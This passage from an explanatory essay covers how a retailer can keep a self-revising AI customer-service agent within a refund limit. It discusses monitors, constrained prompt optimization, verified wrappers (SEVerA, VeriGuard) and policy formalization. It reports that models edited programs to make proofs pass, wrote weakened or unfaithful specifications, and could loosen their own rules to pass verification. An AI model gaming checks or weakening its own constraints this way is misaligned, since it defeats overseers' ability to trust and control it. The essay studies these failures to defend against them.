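The multiplier may also rise too slowly. CAPO starts each multiplier at 1 and normally uses a step size of 4 for up to six rounds. If the best prompt breaks R1 in 1% of tests and the limit is zero, each round adds only 0.04, so the multiplier reaches 1.24 after six rounds. The breaches then lower the prompt's score by 0.0124, which resolving an additional 1.3% of all complaints would outweigh.

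The retailer could instead start with a very large penalty, say 10,000, so that a single observed breach would rule out any prompt. But a prompt with a true breach rate of 1% has a 67% chance of passing 40 tests without a breach, in which case it would receive no penalty. A large penalty also favours prompts that avoid refunds, which would break R2.

In CAPO's strictest airline test, Dong and colleagues cut the limit on extra tool calls to 50%. The multiplier reached its cap of 10, yet the final prompt still led to 92% more calls than the reference. Transfers to staff reached 95 per 100 dialogues, compared with 20 under a looser limit. If no prompt meets a limit, CAPO returns the one with the highest score anyway, but a retailer using it for anything important would want it to return no prompt.

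Like LinkedIn's filter, a search with strict priority discards every prompt that breaks a rule in testing and compares the rest by reward. No gain in satisfaction can then make up for a detected breach. But the tests can miss breaches, so a prompt with a 1% breach rate can still pass and be selected.

Stating the priority in a prompt is weaker still. In simulated tasks with tools, Wan and colleagues told four models to put safety before the task, and the models still acted unsafely in 7% to 17% of runs, compared with 22% to 33% without any protection. Their method, LCO, has the model list safety constraints before it acts, then generate and combine several candidate actions. Another model judges and ranks the candidates, and the system halts if all of them break the constraints. LCO reduced unsafe behaviour to between 4% and 7%, but a rule that halts the agent protects the retailer only when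 the judging model recognizes the breach. The tested models were old, the newest being Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and current ones may do better.

For R1, the retailer can apply strict priority to each payment instead of each prompt, as its runtime monitor already does. Kushwaha and colleagues report that developers usually use mechanisms outside the learned policy to enforce limits that must hold at every step. Dong and colleagues write that prompt optimization "does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions."

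### Rules that suit the method

Constrained optimization fits rules for which one bad case does little harm and the overall rate is what matters. Reply length is a good example, since a program can count words and one long email does little harm. The retailer may also want the agent to transfer no more than 30% of its cases to staff, but no single transfer breaks that rule. Tone can also be constrained this way if a judge model scores it and people periodically check the scores.

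The same reasoning applies to workloads. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) uses multipliers to stop a controller from sending too many tasks to the same agent, and notes that these workload budgets are "not necessarily hard requirements" once the system is in use.

Constrained optimization only partly fits R3. The retailer could treat R3 as a rule about probabilities and limit the difference between the average discounts offered to men and to women. But this would still permit a small difference, and even equal averages can hide unequal treatment if women receive better offers for coats and worse ones for shoes. The limit could therefore warn of unequal treatment, but it would not prove that R3 holds.

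Limits of this kind are easy to add later. In one chatbot run, Dong and colleagues added a limit on response length after six rounds. They started its multiplier at zero and kept the existing prompt and the other multipliers. The new multiplier rose until the violations stopped. If customers started to complain about exclamation marks, the retailer could add a limit on them in the same way.

The retailer can also run the optimizer's trials with the refund monitor switched on and set another limit, perhaps 3%, on the share of refund requests that the monitor blocks. The search then favours prompts that lead the agent to ask for approval before it tries to pay, which saves customers a delay. If the optimizer's estimate of that share is too low, the monitor will block more requests than expected, but no unapproved payment above the refund limit will go out.

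## Revisions that are proved to keep the rule

A proof that a new version of the agent never breaks R1 covers every case, while even a thousand clean tests can miss a case in which it breaks the rule. If the agent could adopt a new version of itself only after a program had proved that the version keeps R1, the retailer could leave everything else open to change.

### An early idea: the Gödel machine

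*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a routine for acting in the world and a proof searcher. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The program then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is would let the program keep searching, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile.

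The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the rewards and the environment. A retailer has no axioms that predict how customers will respond to an apology, so its agent could prove very few useful rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, however good. The theorem also concerns utility rather than rules, so if the utility function counted only customer satisfaction, the machine might prove that dropping R1 is useful and then drop it.

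It is much easier to prove that a revision keeps R1 than to prove that it serves customers better. The retailer can therefore require a proof that a revision keeps the fixed constraints, and use tests to judge the free parameters.

### How SEVerA builds a new agent

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, divide the work this way. A language model, the planner, writes new agent programs, which can themselves call language models. Let $f$ be such a program, $D$ a set of training examples, and $R$ a score for the program's output. SEVerA looks for the program that solves

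$$\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} R(x, f(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x:\ \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x)).$$

The precondition $\Phi$ defines the valid inputs, and $\Psi$ is the rule that the output must satisfy. The score is an average over examples, as in CAPO, but $\Psi$ must hold for every valid input. For R1, the input $x$ would include the order's refund total $T$ and approval flag $A$, and the output would be a refund. $\Psi$ would require that $T$ plus the refund is at most 200 euros or that $A$ is true.

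The difficulty is that nobody can prove what a language model will write. SEVerA therefore puts a wrapper around each model call. For every wrapper, the planner writes a contract for the output, a program that builds the prompt, and a fallback, which is a short program that satisfies the contract without using a model. When the agent runs, each wrapper works as follows:

1. It sends the prompt to the model and receives an output.
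2. A checker tests the output against the contract, and the wrapper returns the output if it passes.
3. If the output fails, the wrapper adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, up to five times in total.
4. If all five outputs fail, the wrapper returns the fallback's output instead.

Suppose the agent has refunded 150 euros on an order and the model proposes another 80. The checker rejects the proposal because the total would be 230 euros. The model then sees the failed condition in its prompt and might propose 50 euros, which passes the check even if the customer is owed 80. If five proposals fail, the fallback pays nothing and sends the case to staff.

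The planner writes in a restricted form of Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. The verifier tries to prove that each fallback satisfies its contract and that the whole program satisfies $\Psi$. If the proof fails, the planner receives the parts of the program that caused the failure and tries again. Once a program passes, SEVerA can tune the weights of the models inside it to raise its score. SEVerA keeps a pool of verified programs, uses their mistakes to guide further rounds, and returns the program with the highest score.

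In a test on fitting formulas to data, SEVerA produced a verified program for 33 of 35 problems and returned no program for the other two. A retailer whose search found nothing would keep the old version of its agent running.

### Why tuning can't break the rule

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the rule holds for any weights the models might have. Their argument has six steps:

1. A wrapper can return only an output that the checker accepted or the output of the fallback.
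2. The checker accepts an output exactly when it satisfies the contract. Contracts contain only tests that a program can compute, joined by "and", "or" and "not", so the checker can evaluate them completely.
3. The verifier has proved that the fallback satisfies the contract for every valid input.
4. Every output of the wrapper therefore satisfies the contract, whatever the model's weights.
5. The verifier's proof for the whole program uses the wrappers' contracts and no other facts about the models.
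6. Tuning changes the weights but not the contracts, so the proof still applies.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the retailer retrained the model on customer ratings and it began to propose huge refunds, the checker would reject more proposals, but R1 would still hold.

The retailer can also use this kind of proof for the induction from one version to the next. It would put "$T \le 200$ or $A$" in the precondition and require the same condition after each payment. Verifying a new program then proves its induction step. The new version starts with valid records because the retailer verified the old version too. A workflow that relied on its own count of refunds would fail verification, because the verifier could not prove that the count matched the true total.

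### When the fallback takes over

If each output passes the checker with probability $q$, and the five outputs are independent, the fallback fires with probability $(1-q)^5$.

| Share of outputs that pass | Chance that the fallback fires |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 0% | 100% |

R1 holds in every row, but the agent becomes less useful as fewer proposals pass. If only 20% pass, staff have to handle a third of these requests. An agent whose model never produces a valid proposal still complies with R1 but is no more useful than the fallback.

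Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification, because SEVerA tells the model what was wrong with its last attempt. In a test where the agent added proof annotations to Dafny programs, this feedback reduced the share of cases that ended in the fallback from 9.1% to 5.1%, and the success rate rose from 88.8% to 97.0%.

Tuning can make the fallback rarer too, because SEVerA rewards outputs for satisfying the contract as well as for doing the task well. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to write a formula in a fixed grammar, tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. No output broke the grammar before or after tuning. The test set had fewer than 50 problems, so the gain was about six more correct answers.

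Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a guarded program can score at least as well as the unguarded model, but only if the score ranks every output that keeps the rule above every output that breaks it. Customer ratings don't meet that condition. A customer who gets 300 euros at once will probably give a better rating than one who has to wait for a manager, so the retailer should expect R1 to reduce customer satisfaction somewhat.

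### Results in customer service

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. The rule required every tool call to pass the checker from Agent-C, the runtime monitor that tests the order of actions. All the systems in the table used Qwen3-8B.

| System | Retail: violations | Retail: tasks passed | Airline: violations | Airline: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
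| Model alone | 76.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| Agent-C | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Self-evolution without constraints | 10.3% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 44.7% |
| SEVerA | 0% | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% |

Self-evolution without constraints used the same search, but the planner did not have the formal policy and nothing verified its programs. The pass rate improved greatly, but the agent it produced still broke the policy in a quarter of airline cases. A business that judged the agent only by the tasks it completed would probably have deployed it.

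The checker that guards the tool calls also counts the violations, as in Agent-C's own tests, so the pass rates are more informative than the violation counts of zero. SEVerA's pass rates were 4.2 points higher than those of unconstrained self-evolution on retail tasks and 7.9 points higher on airline tasks. The test had fewer than 100 retail tasks and about 40 airline tasks, so these differences come to roughly four and three tasks. They are good evidence that the constraints did not make the agent worse, but only weak evidence that they made it better.

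Banerjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the planner's access to the rule, which lets it write wrappers for particular mistakes. In the customer-service program they publish, one wrapper prompts the model to try something different when it repeats an action. When the checker rejects a call, another wrapper lists the steps that have to come first, such as looking up a reservation before changing it.

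When the program ran out of permitted actions in these tests, the fallback transferred the customer to a member of staff. It produced the final output in 15.6% of retail cases and 21.6% of airline cases. Used alone, the fallback would have completed only about 5% of the tasks.

The researchers did not tune the model in the customer-service tests, because training on such long conversations would have cost too much. The results therefore show that an agent can rewrite its program under a proved rule while its model stays the same. For customer service, only the proof supports the claim that the rule also survives retraining. Qwen3-8B is also a small model from 2025. Larger models break policies less often without any guard, so a retailer using one would probably benefit less from the wrappers and see fewer transfers to staff.

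A test with a stronger model suggests that larger models still have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add annotations to Dafny programs so that the verifier could prove them correct. In 8.1% of its outputs on one benchmark, it changed the program itself, which can make the proof easier. With unconstrained self-evolution, the rate was still 5.1%. SEVerA's wrappers reduced it to zero by returning the original program whenever the model changed the program's code.

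### What the proof takes for granted

SEVerA's guarantee depends on the checkers. The system assumes that the stated contracts of its library functions are correct, and that these functions always finish and always give the same answer to the same input. A lookup of an order's refund total breaks the last assumption, because a payment in another conversation can change the answer. Even with a verified program, the retailer has to make the check and the payment one indivisible step. SEVerA also assumes that the tool that translates the verified program into Python makes no mistakes.

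The verifier's proofs depend on axioms that people supply. In the customer-service tests, one axiom states that transferring the customer to a person always complies with the policy. The proof that the fallback is compliant relies on this unproved axiom. The axiom is safe for R1, because a transfer pays out no money. But if the retailer had a rule against transferring customers whose identity the agent hasn't checked, the axiom would be false, and the verifier would approve a fallback that breaks the rule.

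Some rules have no compliant fallback. On the last day for a reimbursement under R2, passing the case to staff doesn't meet the deadline unless they pay that day. When R1 and R2 conflict over an unapproved 350-euro refund, no program can satisfy both rules, so the verifier would reject every candidate. This helps the retailer learn of the conflict before the agent meets it. The retailer could obtain a proof by adding "an approval is on record" to the precondition, but the guarantee would then not apply to orders without an approval. SEVerA also proves only that a program finishes, not how soon, so it can't guarantee that the program meets a deadline.

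In the τ²-bench tests, the rule covered tool calls, given the earlier calls in the conversation, but not what the agent told the customer. For R1, the checker would also need a record of the order's refunds from previous conversations. The proof concerns the formal rule, which may differ from the policy its author intended.

A proof also protects the retailer only if the verified program is the one that runs. The agent should therefore be unable to change the axioms, the verifier, the rule or the installation script. For R1 alone, a monitor at the payment system gives the same protection with fewer assumptions. The retailer gains most by using both, because the verified program finds permitted actions more often than a blocked agent would, and the monitor stops a forbidden payment if one of the proof's assumptions is false.

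### VeriGuard: proving the checker

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses proof more narrowly, to verify the function that checks the agent's actions but not the agent itself. A user describes a safety rule in ordinary language, and a language model writes a Python function to enforce it, along with formal conditions the function should meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs automatically generated tests, and uses the Nagini verifier to prove that the function meets the conditions. The function then checks each action before the agent carries it out.

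For R1, the function would receive the refund total, the proposed amount and the approval flag, and the proof would show that the function never allows a forbidden combination of them. But a second language model fills in those three values at runtime by reading the agent's records. If that model misreads a customer's claim as an approval, the function will correctly apply the rule to a false input. The retailer should therefore take R1's values directly from its database.

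The proof doesn't cover the translation of the rule into formal conditions either. Miculicich and colleagues say the proof's value depends on a person confirming that those conditions express what the user meant. SEVerA instead starts from rules and checkers that people have already supplied.

On a benchmark in which a web agent had to refuse certain actions for certain users, VeriGuard caught 100% of forbidden actions with GPT-4.1 but 99% with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the paper's claim that the system blocks every violation is not quite right. Between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked were ones the rules permitted. On a second benchmark, which tested access to hospital records, it made no errors with any of the three models.

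VeriGuard also reduced the success rate of attacks on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. The proof probably contributed little to this result, because a simpler guard that relied on a language model's verdict also reduced the rate to zero. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed 63.3% of their tasks, compared with 40.2% with the simpler guard. In this setup, it blocked only the offending tool call and prompted the agent for a new plan. When it prompted for a new plan without blocking anything, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When it stopped the whole task at the first violation, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed no tasks.

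### Statistical guarantees for everything else

A proof that a revision keeps R1 doesn't show that customers will get better service. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when an agent whose model weights stay fixed can safely adopt a change to its prompts, tools or code based on tests. They worry that a revision may fix the cases that prompted it but worsen others that used to go well.

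Let $Z$ be the share of cases in which the current agent fails, and let each case have a score between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the amount that the revision adds to the overall average score through the failed cases, and $D$ the average size of the change, up or down, in the cases that went well. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \ \ge\ L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

The formula counts every change in the successful cases as a loss. If the agent fails in 30% of cases and a revision has $L = 0.08$ and $D = 0.05$, the average score rises by at least $0.08 - 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.045$.

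The retailer can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The estimate of $L$ must reach a minimum and the estimate of $D$ must stay below a maximum. The gain must also remain positive after allowing for errors in the estimates. Suppose the minimum and maximum are the values above, and that the possible errors are 0.01 for $L$ and 0.02 each for $D$ and $Z$. The guaranteed gain falls to

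$$0.08 - 0.01 - (0.7 + 0.02)(0.05 + 0.02) \approx 0.02.$$

The probability of adopting a revision that gains less than the guaranteed amount is below a limit that depends on the size of the tests. The guaranteed gains add up over successive revisions, as long as the agent is tested afresh each time and the combined probability of an estimation error stays small.

These guarantees cover averages, so they are unsuitable for R1 and allow serious harm to small groups. If successful cases change by 0.05 on average, a type of case that makes up 5% of them could go from always succeeding to always failing. For the retailer, every gift return might fail. A stricter version of the rule protects all groups above a chosen size, but for groups of 5% it may need around 20 times as many test cases.

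The score can also differ from what the retailer wants. If the two differ by up to 0.01 in each case, the guaranteed gain in the example disappears, because the score may be too low for the old version and too high for the new one. The basic theory also assumes that customers bring the same mix of requests whichever version they use. This assumption fails if word spreads that the agent is generous and more people ask for refunds.

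A cautious rule also rejects many good revisions. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate changes to an agent that solves data-science problems. Only two passed the original validation, but in later measurements on separate tasks, 26% to 39% met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. One rejected candidate raised the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 points.

The two gates eventually stop the agent from improving. If the maximum for $D$ is 0.05 and the agent fails in 10% of cases, the rule can't approve any change once the average score reaches 0.955, even before allowing for errors. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with a second rule, which subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of the full amount allowed. But smaller improvements take more tests to confirm. In the worst case they analyse, halving the distance to a perfect score doubles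 the minimum number of test runs.

The retailer can run these tests of service quality after the proof. Suppose the agent rewrites its refund workflow to offer an exchange first. The verifier checks whether the new program keeps R1, and the retailer tests the program only if it does. If the new program passes the tests when it shouldn't, customers may get worse service until the retailer restores the old version, but the agent still can't pay an unapproved refund above the limit.

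## Translating policy text into rules a program can check

Monitors, contracts and verifiers start from a formula such as "$T \le 200$ or $A$". The retailer's staff wrote R1 as a sentence: without a recorded approval, the agent pays no more than 200 euros in total refunds on an order. Formalization turns the sentence into predicates and logic that a program can evaluate. If the formula differs from what the staff meant, a monitor that works correctly will still enforce the wrong rule.

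### From a sentence to a formula

Formalizing R1 takes four steps:

1. Choose the predicates. The sentence mentions refunds, an order, a total and an approval, and the program needs a quantity or a test for each.
2. Fix the data that each predicate reads. A "recorded approval" could be a manager's entry in an approvals table or a note in the customer's file.
3. Write the logic that connects the predicates.
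4. Test the formula on cases that the rule's owner has already decided.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Suppose a customer has received 150 euros in cash and a 60-euro voucher for the same order. If a voucher counts as a refund, the total is 210 euros and the agent has broken R1; otherwise, the total is 150 euros. Or suppose a member of staff refunds 150 euros and the agent adds 80. The order's refunds total 230 euros, but the agent has paid only 80, and the sentence limits what "the agent pays". The formula used so far counts every refund on the order, a decision nobody at the retailer consciously made.

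The retailer must also choose which exchange rate to use for refunds in other currencies. If a Swedish customer asks for 2,250 kronor back, the refund is 200.89 euros at 11.2 kronor to the euro, which is over the limit, and 199.12 euros at 11.3, which is under it. The retailer could use the rate on the day of the order or the day of the refund, but it must not revalue earlier refunds every day. Otherwise an order's refund total could rise from 199 to 201 euros overnight, and R1 would become false without any new payment.

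The expiry of approvals can break the induction in the same way. If an approval lapses after seven days and the formula requires a valid approval to exist now, an order with an approved refund of 350 euros will violate R1 on the eighth day. The program should therefore test the approval at the moment of payment. Suppose the owner decides that vouchers and staff refunds count, that the order date sets the exchange rate, and that each approval $a$ has a maximum total $L_a$ and an expiry time $e_a$. If $T_o$ is the total already refunded on order $o$, the agent may refund a further $x$ euros at time $t$ only if

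$$T_o + x \le 200 \quad\text{or}\quad \exists a \in \mathrm{Approvals}(o):\ t \le e_a \ \wedge\ T_o + x \le L_a.$$

The owner can then settle some test cases:

| Refunded so far | Approval | Proposed refund | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 euros in cash | None | 50 euros | Pay |
| 150 euros in cash | None | 50.01 euros | Block |
| 120 euros in cash and a 60-euro voucher | None | 30 euros | Block |
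| 150 euros, paid by staff | None | 80 euros | Block |
| 200 euros in cash | Up to 300 euros, expired yesterday | 80 euros | Block |
| Unknown, because the lookup failed | None | 10 euros | Block |

A formula that ignores vouchers passes the first two tests and fails the third.

### Ambiguity, omission and conflict

A policy can leave a question open for different reasons, and each needs a different fix. An ambiguity has several definite readings, such as "refund" with or without vouchers, and the owner has to choose one. An omission gives no answer. R1, for example, does not mention expiry or currency, so the owner has to add the missing terms. In a conflict, two clear clauses require incompatible actions, as R1 and R2 can for a 350-euro coat, and the owner has to set a priority or change a clause. A vague word such as "misleading" is harder to fix because it has no short list of readings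 to choose from.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, offers four questions for finding these problems before an agent runs. Does the clause cover this situation? Does it settle the borderline cases? Does it combine clearly with other clauses? Does it rely on an unstated assumption? Cao applied them to the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy.

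Cao's catalogue lists ten of the 17 as gaps in what the policy covers and none as direct conflicts between clauses. The boundary between gaps and ambiguities is loose, however. The retail policy lets the agent call certain tools "once per order" but doesn't specify whether a failed call counts. Cao lists this as a gap, but it is also an ambiguity, because "once" could mean one attempt or one success.

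### What agents do with an unclear policy

Cao also examined 1,968 benchmark runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 to see whether the loopholes mattered. In one airline task, a customer wants a new destination for the return leg of a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to such flights but doesn't address cancelling the booking and making a new one. Kimi passed the customer to human staff in all four of its runs, which the benchmark scored as correct. GPT-5 did the same in two runs and booked a separate flight in the other two, which the benchmark scored as failures. Cao considers both readings of the policy defensible.

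Seven airline tasks depended on a loophole. The three models succeeded in 37% of runs on these tasks and in 51% on the others. GPT-5's success rate fell from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on these seven, while the other two models' rates fell by only about five points, or one to two runs out of 28. The evidence that the loophole lowered success rates therefore comes mainly from GPT-5. It was the strongest model on the other tasks, which makes it less likely that the seven were simply harder. Repeated runs of the same model also varied more on the seven tasks.

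Neither loophole in the retail policy affected any run, because the retail tools reject further changes once the agent has modified an order. Code can close a gap that the text leaves open, but the programmer then decides how to interpret the policy. The retail policy is also simpler than the airline one, so Cao cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the tools.

The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven airline tasks but left the policy unchanged. They set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the same clause. A retailer that settles voucher disputes one at a time could build up contradictory test cases in the same way.

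Real policies cause even wider disagreement. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear passages in Amazon's public return policy. Under one passage, returned items should have their tags, seals and original packaging, but it is unclear whether a customer who has lost the box gets a smaller refund or none. Each request was combined with ten customer personalities, giving 400 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated customer negotiated separately with four agent models, and each conversation ended in one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal.

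All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and all four reached different outcomes in 13.3%. Four-way agreement is a strict test, so repeated runs of the same model are a useful comparison. GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome in 69.5% of paired runs, GPT-5 in 34.2% and gpt-oss-120b in 28.6%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched each other in 21.1%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from individual models interpreting the policy inconsistently across runs. Some comes from the simulated customer, whose messages varied between runs.

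People did not find the requests clear either. Two annotators listed the plausible outcomes for ten requests and disagreed substantially. When Borkakoty and colleagues added a definite rule for each unclear passage in 80 scenarios, the agents' average score for following the policy rose by a modest 0.26 on a five-point scale. This score measures how well the answers fit the policy, not how often the models agree.

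If a fixed constraint leaves a question open, the agent's interpretation of it can change even though nobody has edited the rule. For example, if R1 does not specify whether vouchers count, the agent can switch from one reading to the other when its prompt is changed or its model is retrained.

### How accurately models translate rules

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have language models write them. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), for example, trains models to translate company policies into a language for logic solvers, so that customer-facing chatbots follow those policies.

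The strictest measure of accuracy is whether each translation is logically equivalent to a correct reference formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applied this test to translations of 541 English statements about how parts of Java programs should behave.

The tool Monty has a model write five candidate formulas and discards any that do not compile. A model then describes each remaining formula in English, and a model compares that description with the original statement, clause by clause. Monty also tests the candidates on the program. A candidate fails if the program violates it or if evaluating it causes a crash. Monty keeps the best candidate that passes and the best one that fails. If it has one of each, it finds a concrete case in which they differ and has the programmer choose the right result. Monty can also return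 no formula.

| Statements | Model | First translation correct | Correct among those Monty returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 that a model wrote from correct formulas | GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| The same 96 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| 39 that a person wrote | GPT-oss | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| 66 that were wrong or misleading by design | GPT-oss | 54.5% | 61.3% |

Even the best of these rates is too low to translate a whole policy reliably. If each of 30 clauses independently has a 95.6% chance of being translated correctly, all 30 will be correct only about 26% of the time. Company policies are probably harder to translate because they lack the exact names and types of a Java program.

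Some errors concerned boundaries. One candidate formula for inserting an item into a list wrongly excluded insertion at the end, which is like writing "less than 200 euros" for R1 instead of "at most 200". The last row of the table, which covers statements that did not match the program, is more worrying because a business needs its rule most when the agent's behaviour does not match it. When the models translated these statements, Liu and colleagues observed a bias towards formulas that looked valid.

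Agent-C, the monitor that checks the order of tool calls, provides weaker evidence. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the τ-bench retail policy into Agent-C's language. An agent had the same conformance (100%) and success rate (42.11%) under the generated rules as under the handwritten ones. But these were ordinary tasks, and two different sets of rules can produce similar results if no task exposes the difference.

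Kamath and colleagues print one handwritten rule and one generated rule for the tool that opens a customer's details, and describe both as correct. The handwritten rule requires the agent to have identified the customer first and to open that customer's record. The generated rule, as printed, requires only that some earlier lookup by email succeeded. By itself, it would let an identified customer see someone else's details.

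Experts can also omit a condition when they translate a policy by hand. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The handwritten formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", but doesn't check that the card exists. An invented card number would pass unless another check caught it.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. One model wrote rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon. A program then checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, while a second model judged whether they matched the policy text. The generated rules covered more of the policy than the work of earlier researchers, who had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

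Mondl and colleagues measured how many recorded runs the rules would have blocked, but did not compare the rules with correct translations. On non-adversarial tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. This could mean that the agents nearly always broke the policy, or that the rules were too strict to allow useful work. The researchers did not test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules, and they warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protections off. Cedar also stores nothing between requests, so for R1 the retailer's database would have to supply the refund total with each request.

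### Why a verifier cannot settle the matter

A verifier checks a program only against a formula, not against the policy sentence that the formula translates. If someone translates R1 as a limit on each refund, the verifier can approve a workflow that satisfies the formula but breaks R1.

This gap also appears in tests. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gave two models 303 reasoning problems and found that they could produce valid proofs from formulas that misrepresented the text. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), most research on program verification still judges a specification by whether a program satisfies it.

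Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how a translator can change the meaning to get a proof accepted. They gave ChatGPT-6 a true statement about a polynomial, with a proof that contained a wrong factorization, and asked for the same proof in the formal language Lean. The model supplied the right factorization and Lean accepted the result, but the original written proof is still wrong. A model that translates the retailer's policy could likewise repair or simplify a clause without reporting the change.

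Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. The result rules out a program that can translate every text, but it does not prevent the retailer from translating R1, because the retailer needs only a few answers and its head of finance can decide whether a voucher is a refund.

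### Four ways to check a translation

Test cases are the most direct check. For software repairs, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that a specification reject the old, faulty program and most versions of the correct program that contain a small deliberate error. The retailer could alter its refund workflow to ignore vouchers and check that the formula for R1 rejects it. Tests and deliberate errors still cover only situations that someone thought of, so if nobody thinks of vouchers, a formula that omits them will pass every check.

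Comparing independent translations can reveal an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. If two models translate R1 differently, a solver can search for an order on which the formulas disagree, such as one with 150 euros in cash and a 60-euro voucher. The owner then decides how the rule applies to that order, without having to read the formulas. But the comparison can't detect a mistake that every translation shares. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 wrote five formulas for each of 96 statements, and all five were wrong for eight of the statements.

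A third method translates the formula back into plain language. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) do this for parts of two Texas legal codes. A model formalizes a legal rule, describes the formula in English, and formalizes that description. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Rules that failed the check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, so the method detects some errors.

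It can also accept a wrong formula. Suppose the first translation of R1 limits each refund instead of the total. An accurate description of that formula is "No single refund may exceed 200 euros", and formalizing this sentence produces the same formula again. The two formulas agree, but both are wrong. Someone still has to compare the description with the original sentence, and models do this poorly. Monty's comparison ranked a correct formula above an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Back-translation can also miss errors in the data. "Total refunds may not exceed 200 euros" is a fair description of the formula whether or not the database query behind $T$ includes vouchers.

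The last check is the owner's signature, which gives the formula authority but does not make it accurate. *LiveFMBench* (2026) observes that errors in specifications are often subtle, such as an incomplete precondition in a formula that seems plausible. The head of finance is unlikely to spot such an error by reading the formula. She can judge cases much more easily, so the retailer should also show her the disputed orders and their expected results. She can still overlook a case that nobody includes.

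### An agent that drafts its own rules

A self-revising agent could also write the formal rule that its next version must satisfy. It could then pass verification by improving the workflow or by weakening the rule, and it may weaken the rule without intending to cheat. Suppose the agent's workflow issues vouchers through a separate tool and never adds them to the total. If the agent formalizes R1 while looking at that code, it may define $T$ as the sum of card refunds, because that is what the code computes, and the proof will then succeed even though $T$ omits the vouchers.

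Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this situation with ordinary programs. They gave models a written requirement and a program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should have failed verification against a faithful specification. Some of the wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak to expose the error, and others because the model had written the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. Having the model first work out the requirement without the code did not fully solve the problem.

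In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of 500 real software issues unaided and 95.1% when given a correct specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than it had unaided. The faulty specifications usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, but they also give failure rates of 51% for specifications from resolved issues and 92% for those from unresolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below half.

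The retailer can reduce the danger by having a separate model draft the formula from the sentence alone, without access to the workflow. It can also compare each new draft with the rule in force. A solver searches for a state $s$ and a refund $x$ such that

$$\mathrm{allow}_{\text{new}}(s,x) \ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{allow}_{\text{old}}(s,x).$$

Any solution is a payment that the old formula blocks and the new one permits, such as a 60-euro voucher on an order with 180 euros already refunded. The owner can decide whether she wants that change. If there is no solution, the new formula is at least as strict as the old one, though both may share an earlier mistake.

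The comparison assumes that both formulas use the same data. If the agent edits the query behind $T$ to skip vouchers, the solver finds no difference between the formulas. The owner's signature therefore has to cover the queries as well as the formula.

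## Legal standards, brand voice and promises that no exact test captures

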